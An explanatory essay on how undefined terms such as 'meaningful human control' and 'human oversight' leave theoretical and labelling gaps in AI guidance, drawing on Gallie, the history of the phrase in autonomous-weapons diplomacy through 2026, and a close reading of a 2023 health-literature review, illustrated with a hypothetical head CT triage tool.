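# Undefined ethical terms in AI guidance: how to find theoretical and labelling gaps in claims of human control

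## Contested concepts and the two gaps they leave in AI ethics

AI guidance is the loose body of laws, professional standards, ethics codes and company policies on how to build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it relies on ethical terms whose meaning people dispute. Two such terms concern people's role in automated decisions. "Meaningful human control" is the idea that humans, not computers, should remain in control of relevant decisions and morally responsible for them. "Human oversight", the term in the European Union's AI Act, means monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the risks of its use.

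"Meaningful human control" and "human oversight" are widely used, but neither has a settled meaning. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, still describes the concept as "relatively vague and contested". *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes that laws and ethical guidelines put oversight at their centre, while its definition and the conditions for achieving it remain underexplored. In medicine, Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health*, reviewed how writers use "meaningful human control" and named two dangers. The first is a theoretical gap, in which people use a term as if its meaning were settled, but nobody has worked out what it requires in the setting at hand. The second is a labelling gap, in which people treat a system as justified because it carries the term, without asking whether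 its use is justified.

In a hypothetical case, a vendor offers a hospital an AI tool that looks for bleeding on head CT scans (cross-sectional X-ray images of the brain). When the tool finds a suspected bleed, it flags the scan and moves it to the top of the radiologist's reading list. The brochure describes the tool as "under meaningful human control". Whether that phrase gives the hospital any reason to buy the tool depends on what kind of term it is.

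### What makes a concept contested

W. B. Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) gave the standard account of such concepts, beginning with two sentences about a painting. People may dispute "This picture is painted in oils" because they suspect tempera, but they agree on what "painted in oils" means, whereas people who dispute "This picture is a work of art" disagree about the term itself. Gallie observed that this second kind of dispute usually continues even after everybody notices that the word serves different purposes for different people, with each side offering reasons for its own use. He thought that some of these disputes are genuine, and that "perfectly respectable arguments and evidence" sustain them even though no argument can resolve them.

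His model was an imaginary championship in a game similar to skittles. Nobody keeps score, and the team that plays best is the champion. One team concentrates on speed, another on direction, and another on spin. Each team's supporters call it the true champion and try to persuade the other supporters, so they are arguing about both which team is best and what makes a team best.

From this model Gallie drew seven conditions. Here they are, each applied to human control.

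1. *The concept is appraisive*: to apply it is to credit something with a valued achievement. "Meaningful human control" fits, since a vendor who prints the phrase is praising the tool. "Human in the loop" fits less well. It refers to an arrangement in which a person takes some part in each decision, whatever that part achieves, and taken literally it only describes a workflow.
2. *The achievement is internally complex*, although people credit its worth to the whole. This fits. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) recounts an analysis by Robbins that takes the phrase apart word by word, and it draws on a description by Boardman and Butcher with several parts: a person must be able to make informed choices, in adequate time, that influence the system.
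3. *The achievement is variously describable*: people can rank its parts in different orders without contradicting themselves. This fits too. A radiologist may put first the power to overrule a flag, and the hospital's lawyer may put first a named person who answers for a missed bleed.
4. *The concept is open*: what counts as the achievement changes with circumstances, in ways nobody can prescribe beforehand. Surgical robots supply an example in the literature that Hille and colleagues reviewed. With a robot that has no autonomy, the surgeon controls it by directing its movements. With an autonomous one, control may consist of monitoring the robot and selecting one of the strategies it generates.
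5. *Each party knows that others contest its use*, and has some grasp of their criteria. This fits the weapons debate, where the phrase began. The United States preferred "appropriate human judgment", as a commentary from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law recounts, although its author thinks the two phrases come to the same thing. It fits medicine badly. Many of the health texts in the 2023 review call the concept relevant without explaining what they mean by it, and a writer who has given no reading of a term has nothing to defend against a rival reading.
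6. *The rival uses descend from an exemplar* whose authority all sides accept. This is doubtful. For democracy, Gallie pointed to a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality. Human control has no obvious equivalent. A doctor who examines, decides and signs might serve in medicine, and a military commander in war, but these are different models. Gallie did relax the condition for art, where he admitted several independent traditions.
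7. *Competition between the rival uses plausibly sustains or improves the original achievement.* Nobody has shown this for human control. Gallie left the question open even for democracy, where he thought the rivalry might merely fan existing conflicts.

The doubts about a common exemplar and useful competition matter because Gallie added those two conditions to distinguish an essentially contested concept from a "radically confused" one, which the other five do not do. A radically confused concept is a word that covers two ideas nobody would dispute if they were separated. Some of the argument about human control may be confusion of this kind. If the vendor means that a radiologist can ignore a flag, and a regulator means that someone can answer for the outcome, they may not disagree. They are using one name for two requirements, and could quickly clear up the confusion by discussing what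 each of them means.

Philosophers have also attacked the basis of Gallie's idea. They argue that if the parties share enough to be arguing about the same thing, that common ground ought to let them settle the dispute, and if they share too little, they are arguing about different things. A weaker notion avoids this difficulty and is enough for reading AI guidance. It defines a contested concept as one that people agree matters but whose proper meaning they dispute for reasons that argument has not settled. Human control is a contested concept in this sense. A writer who leaves the term undefined on the grounds that argument could never settle its meaning has to defend that further claim.

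### Vague, ambiguous and thick terms

An ambiguous word has more than one meaning. In a hospital, "control" can mean command over a machine or the comparison group in a drug trial, and context nearly always shows which. A vague word has an unclear boundary, as "prompt" does in "prompt review" until somebody specifies a limit such as "within ten minutes".

Gallie noted in a footnote that contested concepts are usually ambiguous and vague as well, since different people apply them with different descriptions in mind and a proper use today is no sure guide to a proper use tomorrow. Vagueness in a guideline therefore does not show whether a term is contested. The practical test is whether sharper wording ends the dispute. In *When I say … essentially contested concept*, a short essay for medical educators, Bowker and Atkinson (2026) argue that precision cures vagueness and analysis resolves confusion,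 but neither removes a contest over values. In their example, medical professionalism, some doctors stress autonomy and self-regulation while others stress transparency and accountability to society, and no systematic review can decide which good should come first. Similarly, replacing "prompt" with "within ten minutes" in a guideline makes the timing precise but leaves open whether a glance within that time amounts to control.

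Philosophers call a term "thick" when it both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" and "courageous" do. Thick terms need not be contested, since people may agree on nearly every case of cruelty. "Meaningful human control" is thick because it describes an arrangement and approves of it. Philosophers disagree about whether the description can be separated from the approval. Using a checklist assumes that it can. If so, a hospital could list the plain facts (who looks at the scan, for how long, and with what power to change the result) and evaluate them separately. If not, any such list leaves something out, and somebody still has to judge whether the facts on it amount to control worth having.

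### Concept and conception

A conception is one reading of a contested concept, specific enough to determine what satisfies it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin illustrated the difference between a concept and a conception with the example of a father who tells his children not to treat others unfairly. The father is appealing to the concept of fairness. He has some examples in mind, but he expects his children to apply the instruction to cases he never thought of, and he is prepared to learn from them that something he considered fair was not. If he had told them to settle hard cases by Jeremy Bentham's utilitarian ethics, he would have given them a conception of fairness.

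A guideline that says "ensure meaningful human control" appeals to the concept, as the father does, and leaves the reader to supply a conception. Two reasonable conceptions can lead to opposite verdicts on the same machine. If the hospital decides that a tool is under meaningful human control when a radiologist reads every scan and can overrule every flag, the head CT tool passes. If it decides instead that a person must control each step that affects how soon a patient gets treatment, the tool fails, because it reorders the reading list by itself. A scan with a bleed that the tool misses then waits behind the flagged scans, and no person chose that order.

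Bowker and Atkinson warn that legislating a single definition impoverishes a contested concept, and they regard the long search for consensus definitions in medical education as largely misdirected. Raphael Max argues in an abstract on AI ethics that a normative concept is useful only when it is determinate enough to establish what would satisfy it and what would fail it. Bowker and Atkinson come closer to Max's position when they accept that examiners must finally judge a trainee competent or not, and ask them to make their working conception explicit and revisable. A hospital cannot assess an AI tool against the concept of human control alone, but it can fix a conception for that tool, and say that it has done so, without claiming to have discovered what human control really is.

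### Why guidance adopts words before their content

It is easier to agree on a term than on what it requires, as the talks on autonomous weapons show. *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a 2018 post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, observed that "meaningful human control" had no internationally agreed definition, even though advocates and opponents of autonomous weapons were converging on the need for some degree of human control. In *Filling the Empty Box*, Amoroso and Tamburrini call the phrase a watchword that gained ground "across the opinion spectrum". People who want to ban a weapon and people who want to field it can both sign a statement that contains the phrase.

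Political scientists Christopher Pollitt and Peter Hupe call terms like this "magic concepts". *Of contestation and magic* (2026), from a legal scholar's newsletter, AI, Law, and Otter Things, sets out the four properties they identified: magic concepts are highly abstract, carry a strong positive charge, seem to dissolve dilemmas, and travel from one field to another. Human control has all four. Hardly anyone opposes it, it seems to offer automation without loss of responsibility, and the phrase has moved from missiles to surgery. The newsletter describes why such concepts attract lawmakers: if everyone likes a principle, they can write it into law in abstract terms and sort out the conflicts later. This lets them agree on a rule without choosing between incompatible readings of it, and leaves that choice to whoever implements the rule.

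A drafter may be sensible to leave a term undefined, because the text might not exist otherwise. The danger is that readers may think the text proves more than it does.

When *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) appeared, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles or values for AI, and reviews found them converging on a set close to the four classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt did not think this deserved celebration, because the principles use words such as "fairness" and "dignity", which he classed as essentially contested concepts. People can rationally and sincerely interpret these words in conflicting ways that lead to different requirements, and the difference becomes clear only when somebody tries to put the principle into practice. Agreement on a principle is therefore poor evidence of agreement on what to do.

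A second step in his argument matters more to anyone who buys or audits a system. To get from a principle to a product, people must turn the principle into norms and the norms into technical requirements, and they make a moral choice at each stage. Wide agreement on the principle does not justify those choices, so each needs its own defence. On this view, the vendor of the head CT tool cannot justify a particular design, such as a button that dismisses a flag, by citing guidelines that endorse human control.

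Mittelstadt conceded that leaving concepts open can, at best, allow "context-sensitive specification of ethical requirements". An emergency department and a screening clinic need different things from a person who supervises an AI tool, and one fixed rule might suit neither. But openness helps only if somebody actually specifies the requirements. Mittelstadt thought medicine was well equipped to do this, with ethics committees, licensing bodies and codes that generations of doctors have tested and revised, while AI development was badly equipped. If he is right, hospitals are better placed than vendors to say what control should mean for their patients.

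His argument rests on a comparison between professions, not on a measurement, and his examples are fairness and dignity. Extending it to human control requires showing that reasonable readings of that term also give different answers in practice, as they do for the reordered reading list.

### The theoretical gap and the labelling gap

Hille and colleagues concluded that no robust concept of meaningful human control yet exists for health. They described the theoretical gap as a tension between the concept, which is still open and needs interpretation, and people's perception of it as a clearly elaborated account of control. They allowed that this perception may be more accurate for weapons, but not for health, because the moral questions about when control counts as "meaningful" seem more varied there and medical decisions involve many people with different moral and legal claims. References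 to ethical principles do not close the gap by themselves, because they stay vague until somebody connects them to the specific context, the values of the people in it, and the applicable ethical and legal standards.

The theoretical gap therefore includes more than missing definitions. A guideline might define a term and still leave a radiologist not knowing what it requires in practice. For example, the AI Act calls for human oversight by people with the necessary skills, training and authority, but *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) notes that defining what this entails is contentious, both conceptually and practically. A hospital must decide which skills are necessary before it can comply.

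The labelling gap arises when people treat meaningful human control (MHC) as a label for some moral or legal virtue of a system, a tendency Hille and colleagues observed. They warn that the use of a system may be "morally or legally justified by the label of MHC itself", with no one considering whether the application is justifiable given the institutions and moral views around it. *Humanwashing* (2026) gives an example from a UK white paper, a miniature case study of healthcare triage in which an AI system makes recommendations to a human. The implication is that the human's presence should reassure the reader, before anyone has asked what that human can do. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* records a similar concern among critics that oversight may merely serve to legitimise imperfect systems.

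Hille and colleagues' evidence for the theoretical gap is a count of what 42 health texts left unspecified. For the labelling gap, they offer an observed tendency and an argument about where it leads, but they did not count how often it happens.

Both gaps are part of a wider problem that many writers on AI ethics discuss. Bleher and Braun (2023), in *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice*, call it the theory–practice gap, a mismatch between theoretical discussion and the real practice of engineering AI. That name is easily confused with "theoretical gap", so "principle–practice gap" is the safer term for the general difference between an ethical principle and what people do in its name. It has many causes, and those Bleher and Braun list include weak incentives, too many tools, the division between ethicists and engineers, and the difficulty of saying who should take the lead when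 many people build a system.

Human control can also fail in practice, when the requirement is clear but the people or systems concerned do not meet it. This failure is easy to mistake for either gap, because from outside all three look like human control that was promised but not delivered. The head CT tool shows how they differ.

| Problem | What it looks like at the hospital | What would help |
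|---|---|---|
| Theoretical gap | The policy says a radiologist must have "meaningful control" of the tool. Two inspectors look at the same night shift and cannot say whether the department complied. | Work out what control requires for this tool and this department. |
| Labelling gap | The board approves the tool because it is "under meaningful human control", and nobody asks whether the hospital should use it on these patients. | Assess the use itself, with control as one consideration. |
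| Failure in practice | The policy says a radiologist must open every scan before signing the report. The log shows that on busy nights some reports went out unopened. | Change staffing, training, software or enforcement. |

Each problem needs its own remedy. More training cannot help staff meet a requirement that nobody has worked out, and a better definition doesn't give a radiologist with forty scans waiting more time to review them. A hospital can define control carefully and achieve it every night, but still fall into the labelling gap if it takes that success as proof that the tool belongs in its emergency department. The problems can also occur together. An undefined term is a convenient label because nobody can show that it doesn't apply to the system.

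### What the hospital knows about the head CT tool

The hospital knows what the tool does with a scan. It also knows that a radiologist will still read every scan and sign every report, and can dismiss a flag. The vendor calls this "meaningful human control", but the brochure does not explain the phrase.

The categories that Hille and colleagues used to sort the health literature turn the missing explanation into questions for the vendor.

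- Who has the control? It might be the radiologist on duty, the head of department who decides how the tool is set up, or the engineers who update the software.
- What is the control for? Health texts mention keeping a system within ethical and legal norms, and also making it possible to hold someone responsible. A design that serves one purpose may do little for the other.
- When does it operate? The radiologist might act before a report goes out, someone might watch the tool continuously, or a committee might look back at missed bleeds once a month.
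- What form does it take? A person who makes the decision is in a different position from one who monitors the tool's output and steps in when something looks wrong.
- Who checks that the control exists? The vendor, the hospital and an outside body would have different reasons to find that it does.

The hospital also doesn't know how often the tool misses a bleed in patients like its own, or how long patients with missed bleeds would wait while the radiologist works through the flagged scans. Answering the questions about control would not provide this information. Even if the hospital knew all of this, it would have to decide separately whether to use the tool, because using a system can be irresponsible when it is under human control.

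## How "meaningful human control" moved from weapons talks to medicine

The vendor of the head CT tool took the phrase "meaningful human control" in its brochure from an argument about weapons. Anyone examining a borrowed term should find out who used it earlier, what they wanted from it, and what they assumed, because some of those assumptions may be false in a hospital.

### From a weapons campaign to texts on health

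*Outgrowing the infancy?*, a blog post by Hille, Hummel and Braun that accompanied their review, sketches the early history of the term "meaningful human control". The British campaign group Article 36 argued in 2015 that such control should apply to each individual attack. From the same year, the United Nations General Assembly's committee on disarmament discussed the idea in side events and panels. In 2018 the European Parliament passed a resolution supporting a ban on autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control.

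Campaigners used the phrase "meaningful human control" to separate weapons that states may use from those they may not. Human Rights Watch (2018) told diplomats in Geneva that requiring such control over a weapon's critical functions (selecting and attacking targets) was "effectively the same as a prohibition" on weapons without it.

General guidance on AI extended the phrase beyond weapons. A 2019 review of barriers to AI in healthcare management cites the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, for the requirement that humans keep meaningful control so that they remain morally responsible and accountable. The review describes this requirement as covering decision-making in general, with no mention of attacks.

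Guidance from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is easier to misread. In 2017 the IEEE recommended measures to secure "meaningful human control of weapons systems", including audit trails, clearly identifiable operators, and systems that can explain their decisions. Hille and colleagues quote this recommendation twice in their review of health texts, once when discussing the conditions for control and once as an example of support for the idea. Audit trails may suit a hospital just as well, but somebody has to argue for that, and the IEEE did not do so in the passage they quote.

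The earliest health text that Hille and colleagues found dates from 2016, and more than 80% of their sample appeared in 2019 or later. Some health writers knew the term's history. Van der Waa and colleagues, writing about triage, explained that the weapons debate grew out of a fear that nobody would be held responsible for war crimes committed by machines. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's 2018 philosophical account probably made the term easier for health writers to adopt, because it sets out conditions for autonomous systems of any kind.

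### What diplomats gained from an undefined term

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. A precise definition of human control would probably have lost the support of one side or the other.

Two speeches from September 2026 illustrate this, both in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. Austria's delegate said that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons and asked for negotiations on a new protocol. Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions. He too called human control an important element in complying with the law, but said states should decide its forms and methods for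 themselves.

The claim that vagueness kept the talks going is an inference, since nobody can test how they would have gone with an agreed definition. Ukraine's delegate came close to confirming it, telling the CCW's expert group that leaving control and judgement undefined "can be a deliberate strategy", but that states should adopt it aware that some might exploit the gap to break the law. Panama's delegate, however, said that human control was neither new nor vague after more than ten years of discussion.

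The drafting history suggests that the idea of human control was still fairly vague in 2025, when the group's chair was asking delegations what their central phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", committed them to. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, he asked whether people could exercise judgement and control indirectly, for instance before a system selects and engages a target by itself.

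### Why states argued over word order

In 2023 the United States proposed that AI weapons should involve "appropriate levels of human judgment", reflecting its preference for "judgment" over "control". iTnews' *Nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* reported that Human Rights Watch challenged the United States to define "appropriate". The expert group's working draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, still used the phrase "context-appropriate". By July 2026 the chair's draft report required "human judgement and control" without that qualifier.

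Campaigners continued to read these drafts as support for their own term. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the coalition Stop Killer Robots urged states to keep every element that helps to ensure "meaningful human control", although the drafters had worded the central requirement differently.

At the group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the chair proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment", which would make "human" describe only "judgment" rather than both nouns. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records the argument that followed.

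Israel's delegate welcomed the change. He said the old phrase seemed to require ongoing human control over a weapon in operation, whereas people might exercise judgement through design, mission planning or the decision to activate. The British delegate argued that human mechanisms are only one of the many kinds of control armed forces rely on. Pakistan's delegate replied that "control" without "human" suggests that a machine could control itself. Norway's delegate called the original phrase "already a major concession" and worried that delegating more tasks to machines would shrink the human role. China also wanted to return to the original order, so the split was not simply between major military powers and everyone else.

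Much of the disagreement was about when people must have control. The chair's proposal allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from an attack's anticipated effects that it would comply with the law. Pakistan's delegate objected that this determination could become a substitute for control. A commander could make it in good faith and satisfy the paragraph, even if they could do nothing about the weapon afterwards. Ireland proposed that people must also remain able to give effect to their judgement throughout the system's operation. Singapore's delegate thought this impossible for air defence, where incoming threats arrive within seconds, and Finland's pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return. Norway's delegate answered that the Irish wording required people to be able to apply their judgement to the system only when the law called for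 a judgement, not constantly.

These rival conceptions of control differ on whether a sound judgement before the weapon starts can be enough, or whether people must also be able to act on a new judgement when the facts change. Hospital staff could disagree in the same way about the head CT tool. The committee that tested it last spring may regard its approval as the control, while the radiologist on duty may think control means being able to reorder tonight's reading list.

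### The 2026 agreements and how people read them

The expert group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September 2026, officially still 4 September because the chair had stopped the clock. The new word order remained. Presenting the report the following week, the chair described a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict, and a specification of how "such control and human judgment is exercised", according to the United Nations transcript. That transcript is automatic and unofficial, so it is better evidence for the order of the words than for the full sentence.

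People read the agreed words differently from the start. Hours before the adoption, Turkey's delegate said, according to another United Nations transcript, that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control. Watson's German-language report, *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026), quoted Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, as saying that the text reaffirmed the need for substantial human control, which she called the decisive point. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) gives the requirement as "human control and judgment", which puts "human" back in front of both nouns.

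The cuts may matter more than the word order. Human Rights Watch reported that Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes that removed references to ethical considerations and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. A month earlier, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had defended the draft's requirements for testing, predictability and reliability. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called them "essential to ensuring that human control is meaningful". By that standard, the states kept the requirement of control but gave up part of what would make it meaningful, although the chair said that the report still requires that people can understand a system's use and anticipated effects.

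The report then went to the CCW's Review Conference, which ended on 21 November 2026. As the conference opened, WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that at least 50 states wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, while the United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, reported that the conference gave the experts a mandate to develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and to recommend its legal form in 2028. The conference's president, Julien Thoni, told reporters that some delegations had objected to the verb "negotiate". The parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, or "elaborate", according to the Associated Press story *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, carried by WFTV.

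Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty remained possible. Thoni agreed, noting that the parties had begun work on an international instrument after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Beatrice Fihn, who founded the advocacy group Lex International, said the parties were "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

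Under the 2023 mandate, the experts had to formulate elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature, whereas the new mandate requires them to produce the instrument but still leaves its nature open. This is a real step, and states that want a treaty now have a date to hold the others to. But the consensus rule still applies, so the United States and Russia, which both opposed a binding agreement in 2026, can refuse one again in 2028. Both camps can accept the word "instrument" because it could mean a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines.

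### Testing the term's assumptions in a hospital

Article 36's demand for control over every attack suggests one commander and one weapon. By 2026, however, the chair of the talks referred to "the personnel planning, deciding upon, or carrying out the attack", and the draft placed them under a responsible chain of command. A hospital's AI tool has no single chain of command. In a text on surgical robots, Ficuciello and colleagues divide the duties among doctors, other staff, institutions, insurers, engineers and manufacturers. In a software update, the engineers behind the head CT tool might change its threshold for flagging a scan, and the reading list would then change without anyone at the hospital doing anything.

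The weapons debate can treat control as a matter for the people who operate the system, because the target of a missile has no say in its use. Hille and colleagues point out that patients' preferences are fundamentally important in medicine, and that patients or relatives may rule out a treatment because of their values. A surgeon could have complete command of a robot and still wrong a patient who never agreed to robotic surgery. Ficuciello and colleagues add that a patient may need to know about the surgeon's power to override the robot before giving consent.

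The head CT tool is a harder case, because the patient in the scanner cannot consent for the patients who wait longer as a result. A nurse who sorts patients by urgency also makes some of them wait without asking them, so the lack of consent alone is not a reason to reject the tool. The hospital should still decide who looks after the interests of patients further down the list.

Campaigners who doubt that anyone controls a weapon conclude that nobody should use it. This makes sense if holding fire is the safe choice. In medicine, failing to act often severely harms the patient. Ficuciello and colleagues accept that surgeons may have to give up meaningful human control in some emergencies, when letting the robot act would benefit the patient. At the hospital, requiring a radiologist to approve every change to the reading list would increase control, but a patient with a bleed might have to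 wait for approval.

This contrast is not absolute either, since in Singapore's air-defence example, waiting for a person to decide could also lead to deaths. But a state that bans an uncontrolled weapon at least resolves the campaigners' worry about it, while a hospital that rejects an uncontrolled tool still has to get its scans read in time.

International humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, and Israel's delegate told the expert group that it is sufficient. However, states have not agreed on a rule specific to these weapons. Medicine has many working rules for individual decisions, including standards of evidence, liability law and a framework of medical ethics. Hille and colleagues argue that these already set minimum requirements for control, which clinicians, patients and relatives can claim as rights. A vendor's phrase cannot lower those minimums, so the hospital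 should ask what the phrase adds to them. The medical rules also have gaps, and one text in the review notes that current legal accountability makes no provision for a non-human actor.

Diplomats left the term open because they needed words that 128 states could accept, and they could put off the details for years. That reason is also much weaker in a hospital, which needs to know what the radiologist must do on the first night the tool runs.

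Some of the weapons debate does apply to medicine. Nigeria's delegate warned that indirect control must not become a cover for "nominal or ineffective human involvement", and Ficuciello and colleagues likewise use "meaningful" to rule out a person who rubber-stamps what a robot does. The measures in the draft report would help patients more than the phrase would. Bonnie Docherty listed them in Human Rights Watch's statement to the expert group, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026): limits on targets, time, space and number of engagements, a rule that only a human can change the mission's parameters, and the ability to deactivate the weapon. A hospital could restrict the head CT tool to certain scanners and hours, require a named person to approve any change of threshold, and make sure that staff can switch it off. Norway's delegate wanted a limit on engagements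 before somebody reauthorises the weapon. The hospital's version might be a cap on how many scans the tool can move before a radiologist checks the list.

### Questions to ask about a borrowed term

1. *Who used the term earlier, and what did they want?* Article 36 wanted limits on weapons. The vendor of the head CT tool wants to sell it.
2. *What does the cited passage cover?* Open it and look for the setting. The IEEE's list appears in a review of health texts, but the IEEE wrote it about weapons.
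3. *Did earlier users have a reason to leave the term undefined, and does that reason apply here?* A committee that needs many signatures may have one. A buyer seldom does.
4. *Have they changed the wording since?* If so, find out which side asked for the change and what it hoped to avoid.
5. *Who is missing from the case they had in mind?* For weapons, the typical case leaves out a patient who can refuse, and a vendor who can alter the system after the sale.
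6. *What happens to people while everyone waits for better control?* If waiting does harm, more control is not automatically safer.
7. *Which rules in the new setting already cover the same ground?* If the term adds nothing to them, the rules themselves are the better thing to cite.

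## Counting what guidance leaves undefined

Finding a theoretical gap requires collecting a body of texts, asking the same questions of each one, and counting the questions left unanswered. Knowing where a term came from doesn't show whether the people who use it now have worked out what it requires. One vague brochure proves little, since the vendor may be relying on a definition that everybody in the field knows. Hille and colleagues used this method to study "meaningful human control" in health, and their review is a useful example because its numbers support a narrower claim than they seem to at first.

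### How the 2023 review built its sample

Hille and colleagues searched Google Scholar, PubMed, ScienceDirect, Scopus and Web of Science for texts that contained the phrase "meaningful human control" and a word beginning with "health", "medic" or "clinic". They accepted anything published up to 27 September 2021, including policy documents, and found 583 records. Removing duplicates, inaccessible texts and texts that weren't in English or German left 398. They then used titles and abstracts to discard texts that mentioned health only as an example, and checked that the rest used the term, which left 39.

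They also went through 84 AI ethics guidelines that Anna Jobin and her colleagues had collected for an earlier review. Only three used the term and concerned health. After merging the two sets and removing one duplicate, they reported a final sample of 42 records.

But 39 plus 3, less 1, is 41, not 42. One of the figures may already allow for the duplicate, or a count may be off by one, so the total is worth checking against the flow chart published with the review before citing it. The difference has little effect here, since 28 texts are 67% of 42 and 68% of 41. Such slips can matter more, as in *Ethical and social considerations of applying artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Ratti, Morrison and Jakab, 2025), which reviewed 164 recent articles. The text gives the number that cover no particular field of medicine as 78, or 48% of the sample, but the table gives it as 100, or 61%. The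 table's entries add up to 164, so 100 is the safer figure.

From the 42 records, Hille and colleagues marked every paragraph that mentioned the term and every paragraph of a subsection that had the term in its heading, which produced 168 passages. They labelled these without a fixed list of categories, sorted the labels into nine groups, and then went back through every passage using all nine. Three groups cover what makes control possible: who enables it, for what purpose, and under what conditions. Four cover control itself: who exercises it, when, how, and against what difficulties. The last two cover who evaluates it and whether the writer endorses it as a guiding principle. If a passage didn't address a group, they coded it "unspecified" for that group.

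### What the coders found

Across the nine groups, "unspecified" applied to between 103 and 161 of the 168 passages (61% to 96%). The review's text gives full figures for three of the groups.

| Question | Answers the coders found | Unspecified |
|---|---|---|
| What is control for? | Keeping to ethical or legal norms, 23 (14%); attributing responsibility, 22 (13%) | 124 (74%) |
| When does it operate? | Looking ahead, 12 (7%); continuously, 8 (5%); looking back, 3 (2%) | 146 (87%) |
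| Does the writer endorse the term? | In favour, 59 (35%); critical, 6 (4%) | 103 (61%) |

The answers for purpose and for time each total 169 rather than 168, presumably because a passage could receive more than one code.

Clinicians were put in control most often, in 25 passages (15%), compared with 5 for patients and 4 for designers. Of the 42 records, 28 (67%) contained only one or two paragraphs on the term, which left little room for detail.

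Only 8 of the 42 records (19%) mentioned tracking or tracing, the two conditions in the best-known philosophical account of human control. Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of humans and the relevant facts. Tracing requires that the system's actions can be traced to the proper moral understanding of somebody who designs or uses it. Hille and colleagues describe a consensus that these conditions are central, but that consensus exists only among the few writers who discuss conditions at all. Some of those writers cite tracing without making clear that it requires human understanding, and a count of mentions would not reveal this omission.

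The table shows that writers endorsed meaningful human control in 59 passages, but indicated when control should operate in only 22 passages overall. So at least 37 of the 59 endorsements (63%) came with no indication of timing. By the same reasoning, at least 15 came with no stated purpose.

### Does "unspecified" mean there is a gap?

A missing definition is a fault only when a writer relies on the term, for instance to recommend a system or impose a duty, and not when the writer mentions it in passing. In one passage in the sample, the writer only asks why, and to what extent, human control is necessary or desirable. Many records contain only a paragraph or two, so the sample probably includes many mentions of this kind.

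Counting by passage also exaggerates the problem. The 28 short records supplied at most 56 passages, so the other 14 supplied at least 112, or two thirds of the total. If a writer discusses control for eight paragraphs and states the purpose of that control in only one, the other seven are coded as "unspecified". The 74% for purpose is therefore the share of passages, not texts, that fail to state one. The 44 passages that do state a purpose could include one from each of the 42 records, which is unlikely but consistent with the published totals.

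The same arithmetic gives a firmer result for when control operates. The 22 passages that indicate this can come from at most 22 records, so at least 20 of the 42 records (48%) never indicate it in any passage the coders examined. In the group with 161 unspecified passages, only 7 others contain an answer, so at least 35 records (83%) have none. That group is probably about who evaluates control, because the only evaluator the review discusses, executive authority, appears just twice.

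Even these minimums apply only to the marked paragraphs. A writer might use the phrase in the introduction and five pages later describe a radiologist who checks each scan before signing the report. The coders would have missed that description unless it repeated the phrase or came under a heading that contained it.

The search was limited in a similar way, because it required the words "meaningful human control" and many people in health write about the same matter under other names. *Implementation Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence Translation Into Health Care Practice*, a scoping review from 2022, treats "human oversight" as a separate feature and lists "human-in-the-loop", "human-on-the-loop" and "human-in-command" as analogous terms in reports outside academic journals. Some accounts under those names are fairly specific. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which came out of a 2025 seminar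 of lawyers, psychologists, computer scientists and others, distinguishes between an operator who monitors single outputs, an expert who reviews borderline cases, and developers who study the system's behaviour over time. It appeared long after the review's cut-off date and is not specific to health, but a search for "meaningful human control" could miss a similar account from any year. The review therefore can't show that health guidance lacks a worked-out idea of human oversight.

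Some of the coded passages, including the IEEE recommendation, are about weapons, as is one of the two contexts in which the coders found an executive authority evaluating control. Hille and colleagues do not report how many such passages there are. Including the IEEE's quite detailed list makes the health literature look better specified than it is, while including a vague sentence about robot armies makes it look worse.

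At least one other person checked each code, but the review does not report how often the coders agreed. A checker who sees a colleague's code may also be inclined to accept it.

These deductions leave a smaller claim. Among texts on health that used the phrase by September 2021, about half or more never indicated when control should operate, four fifths did not mention the leading conditions for it, and writers often endorsed it anyway. This is good evidence of a theoretical gap in that literature, because people were relying on a term without working out what it required. Some researchers had done that work, though, and Hille and colleagues name two exceptions, Ficuciello's team on surgical robots and van der Waa's on triage. A hospital buying a surgical robot in 2021 therefore had some work to start from, but much less was available to one buying a tool that reorders a reading list.

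### What has changed since the review

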